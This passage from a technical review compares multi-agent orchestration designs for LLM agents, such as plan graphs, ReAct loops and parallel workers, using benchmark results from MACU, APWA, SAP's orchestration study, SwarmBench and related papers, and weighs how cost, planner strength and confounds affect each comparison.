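The first, the stronger planner, explains very little of the gain on Odysseys, because using Qwen for both roles achieved 23.5 of the 25.5 points. On the other three benchmarks, most of the gain appeared only with Opus as the planner. A stronger planner may write better graphs, but it can also give the workers instructions for doing their tasks. In the task with the missing font, Opus gave the exact command for installing it. The gains on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web are also small enough to be chance, even with Opus.

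MACU also uses more computation. The Opus calls cost $0.90 per Odysseys task, and each task reserved four times the memory and processors that a single agent needed. The single agent could take at most 200 actions, while MACU could divide the work among several workers, each with its own limit. MACU still did better when Koh and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of actions, and its lead grew as that number increased. That comparison leaves out the planner's calls, so it doesn't equalize total cost.

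Another possibility is that MACU simply gets more attempts. In one test, a single agent could try each task up to eight times and was stopped as soon as the benchmark's own grader reported success. MACU was still ahead for any total up to 200 actions, even though the single agent had help from a grader that a real agent wouldn't have. This is good evidence that MACU's retries are better than blind repetition. However, MACU used Opus as the planner for small Qwen3.5-4B workers, so the stronger planner could account for some of the lead. The test also covered only 36 OSWorld tasks, which seem to favor MACU. With Qwen3.6-27B workers, MACU gained 19.5 points on those tasks but only 4.7 on the full set of 369.

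Running work in parallel is separate from dividing the task. One experiment varied how many workers could run at once on a set of easy Odysseys tasks.

| Maximum workers | Median time | Success | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 min | 53.3% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 7.9 min | 60.4% | 85.8% |

Four workers were 3.2 times as fast as one, close to the maximum possible speedup of four. These times exclude inference overhead, which varied with the load on the computers, so they show the speedup the graphs allow rather than what a user would experience. In the main Odysseys experiment, which measured real time, MACU was 1.47 times as fast as the single agent.

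MACU's success rate was already 53.3% when only one worker could run at a time, so most of its success on these tasks did not require parallel work. The remaining explanations are dividing the task, giving each piece to a fresh worker, and revising the plan. The graph is only part of this, and using a graph that could not change completed only one more of the 36 tasks than using no graph. A planner that handed out subtasks one by one, without writing a graph, might achieve much of the same success, but Koh and colleagues did not test one.

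### Jobs too large for one context

A fresh worker helps most when the job is too large for a single agent's context. *APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides large jobs into subtasks that don't interact and can run thousands of them at once. If a job has several stages, such as summarizing scenes, then acts, then a whole play, the planner starts a new round for each stage.

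The researchers compared APWA with a single model call that handled the whole job. They scored quality from 0 to 1. For the books, the score measures word overlap with reference summaries, and for the records, it measures how accurately the system found personal information to remove.

| Job | One model call | APWA |
|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet* (166 kB) | 0.43, 19 s | 0.42, 157 s |
| *The Dynasts* (942 kB) | 0.21, 76 s, failed in 60% of trials | 0.42, 210 s |
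| *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (10.5 MB) | Always failed | 0.23, 329 s |
| 64 records | 0.78, 37 s | 0.76, 35 s |
| 512 records | 0.16, 41 s | 0.77, 67 s |
| 4,096 records | Always failed | 0.54, 221 s |

A single call summarized *Romeo and Juliet* eight times as fast as APWA and just as well. The Roman history is 63 times as long as the play, but APWA took only about twice as long to summarize it, using more than 2,500 workers at once. The paper's baselines do not include the obvious alternative, a single coding agent that writes a short program to call a model on each record.

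Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their OrchBench simulations. With a 128,000-token context limit, multiple agents produced lower-quality results than a single agent in 82% of model-problem pairs. But multiple agents did better on 100-step graphs, where the single agent had to compress its notes 240 times on average. On smaller graphs, the single agent could keep everything in context and lost no information in transfers between agents.

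### A graph planner among 200 agents

MACU's baseline was a single agent that did all the work itself. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, by researchers at the software company SAP, compared two ways of coordinating the same specialist agents. One system chose the agents, wrote a graph and had software run it. The other was a ReAct loop that called agents as it went and could call several at once, so both systems could run work in parallel.

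The test had 208 scenarios based on SAP's business processes. Its simulated agents revealed information only when a request identified the right order, machine or customer. The table shows the percentage of expected facts that appeared in the final answer.

| Type of scenario | Under 10 agents: graph | Under 10 agents: loop | 200 agents: graph | 200 agents: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1–3 agents needed) | 91 | 96 | 36 | 54 |
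| Parallel | 95 | 92 | 52 | 52 |
| Complex | 87 | 74 | 73 | 82 |
| An agent's first answer is incomplete | 94 | 98 | 32 | 59 |

The graph's clearest advantage was on complex scenarios with few agents to choose from. It led on all four types with 20 to 80 agents, but with 200 it lost on three and tied on one.

The researchers suggest that a graph planner can commit to the wrong agents when there are many similar ones, and that each replan repeats the same unreliable search. A loop can correct its choice after any reply. This is plausible, but the margins of error with 200 agents ranged from about 11 to 30 points, and the tests at the three agent-pool sizes used different scenarios.

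The two systems also used different models to judge the agent's replies. The graph system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the loop used for all its reasoning. In one scenario, a user asks whether a machine will last through two weeks of continuous production, and the agent's first reply leaves out the failure forecast. The coordinator has to notice the gap and ask again. A weaker judge could explain some of the graph system's poor recovery. The researchers accept that their results describe these two systems rather than graphs and loops in general.

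The graph system called fewer irrelevant agents, and its requests matched what the agents needed more often (73% against 57% with 200 agents). But it used more tokens. Without its task manager, it used about 40,000 per event with few agents and 164,000 with 200, compared with 9,000 and 66,000 for the loop. The simulated agents replied after a single model call, so running them in parallel saved little time. If each reply had taken ten minutes, the graph might have compared better with the loop.

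### Models as managers of many workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models manage workers. It has 50 examples of each of eight tasks, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of software failures and writing long surveys. Planners create workers as they go and don't have to write a graph. They cannot use tools or answer directly, and they must all choose their workers from the same six small models.

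The team averaged 50.5 out of 100 with GPT-5.4 as planner, 43.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 25.2 with the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, barely above the 24.4 that the best worker model averaged on its own. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 working alone with tools, so these averages don't show that a team beats a strong single agent.

A team might do better simply because it has a larger budget. To test this, Claude Haiku 4.5 was run alone on four of the tasks, revising its answer until it had spent as much as a team with Haiku as planner. On long surveys, the extra budget raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the team scored 40.5, so spending accounted for about a third of the team's lead. The team also did better on two of the other three tasks. However, its planner could choose workers from other companies' models, which may have different strengths.

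Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of parallel work. AOrchestra, an earlier system, also creates workers as it goes but runs them one at a time. With GPT-5.4 as the planner in both systems, the parallel one scored higher on understanding many documents (48.8 against 36.0) and on surveys (48.2 against 43.6). On wide web searches and software failures, the two were within a point of each other. If parallel work mainly saves time, accuracy should be similar, so the larger gaps may come from other differences between the systems.

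Gao and colleagues also measured how many workers ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest measured saving with a moderate number. Their formula for the saving is

gain = (time spent on model calls + time spent on tool calls) / actual running time

They conclude that efficient planners avoid waiting and repeated work, but repeated work can raise the gain calculated with this formula. The supplier job's gain is 21/16, or 1.31. If a fourth worker needlessly fetches supplier 1's prices again, the total work rises to 25 minutes and the gain to 1.56, although the memo is ready no sooner. A better measure would divide the time a single agent needs by the time the team needs.

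### Declared and executed plans

An agent may not follow its plan, even when the plan is good. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave ReAct agents a plan in their prompt and checked whether the agents carried out its steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. They tested three models on four benchmarks. The agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web (web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena (simulated websites).

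Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. We should expect some decline, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If the agent had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would follow about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of those with six or seven steps, much as DeepSeek-V4 did. The other two models declined more steeply. The measurements are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed only modestly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

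The researchers then built software that enforces each kind of plan instead of leaving it in the prompt. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| ReAct with a plan in its prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| One step at a time, with replanning | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
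| Subgoals given to workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan helped on ALFWorld but lowered success by 10 points on WebArena, so following a plan isn't valuable in itself. The last two methods did best, and both do more than enforce a plan. Trying several plans gives the agent more attempts, but this method still beat three independent ReAct runs, judged the same way, by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena.

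Choosing the best method for each task mattered little. A perfect chooser would have beaten any single method, but on three of the benchmarks, running the best single method three times did about as well. The models also matched methods to tasks no better than if they had chosen without reading the task. On ALFWorld, a judge model's ratings of plan quality were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded (correlations of at most 0.18).

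Oota and colleagues did not test a plan graph with parallel branches, but their results suggest that a model may not follow a graph that is only given in its prompt. If the order of two steps matters, a scheduler should enforce it.

### Parallel agents in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several ways to divide work, and most of them do not require a written graph. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, these include:

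- **Subagents:** Claude gives side tasks to workers, each with its own context, and receives a summary from each one.
- **Agent teams:** a lead agent divides a project among full Claude sessions, which can message one another and share a task list.
- **Dynamic workflows:** a script runs many subagents and checks their results against one another.

Agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, come closest to a plan graph. Their shared list tracks dependencies between tasks, according to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms*. In a dynamic workflow, a script holds the plan "instead of Claude's turn-by-turn judgment", according to the documentation. Anthropic recommends dynamic workflows for jobs such as changing 500 files or researching a question with cross-checks. Like other plans written as code, the script can contain loops but is harder to check in advance.

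The `/batch` command has Claude divide one large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Each subagent works on a separate copy of the code, then submits its part for review. Members of an agent team don't get separate copies, so the documentation advises giving each teammate different files to edit.

Anthropic warns that running several agents at once multiplies token use, but the pages cited here give no typical figure. Subagents use fewer tokens than agent teams because they return only summaries to the main conversation, whereas each teammate is a separate instance of Claude. Osmani says that parallel agents waste tokens on a vague request such as "Build me an app" and do much better with five clearly specified pieces of software. To specify the pieces that clearly, the user must already have done much of the planning.

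### Evidence from newer models

As models improve, a single agent can handle more of the planning itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested additions to an agent that builds machine-learning models, with 24 hours for each task. Three agents working in parallel produced a better best attempt than one agent did. But the system had to choose which attempt to submit without seeing the final scores, and it chose so badly that its submissions were no better overall than a single agent's. The paper concludes that coordinating several agents matters less for modern frontier models in coding environments. The three agents shared one machine, though, which may have slowed them down.

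*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found the opposite in tests of agents that answer questions from data. A planner with specialist workers improved GPT-5.5's accuracy but made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as a single agent. To find out whether the extra calls explained the gain, the study gave the single agent the larger budget and pushed it to keep working, but this closed only a small part of the gap. The agent typically looked something up once and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out. In 50% to 86% of these runs, its answer was the same as before it looked anything up. On one benchmark, 5% of its runs used the web, compared with 98% of the runs with a planner.

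In that study, the planner helped by requesting specific evidence that the single agent never looked for. The study found that a planner adds an investigation only where there was none, so an agent that already investigates thoroughly would gain less from one. Training might teach a single agent to look for such evidence without a planner.

Teams may also make better use of a very large budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B into teams of different sizes. Teams of intermediate size did better than either 100 agents working alone or one team of 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when working in teams, but 0.64% when working alone. At equal cost, teams of ten also overtook agents using the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison priced Qwen by computing time and GPT-5.6 Sol by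 the token, so the result depends on OpenAI's prices as well as the model's efficiency.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of an explicit graph. A direct test would run one recent model twice with the same workers and budget, once with software that enforces the model's graph and once in a loop that can start workers at any time. SAP's comparison comes closest, but its two systems differed in too many other ways to settle the question.
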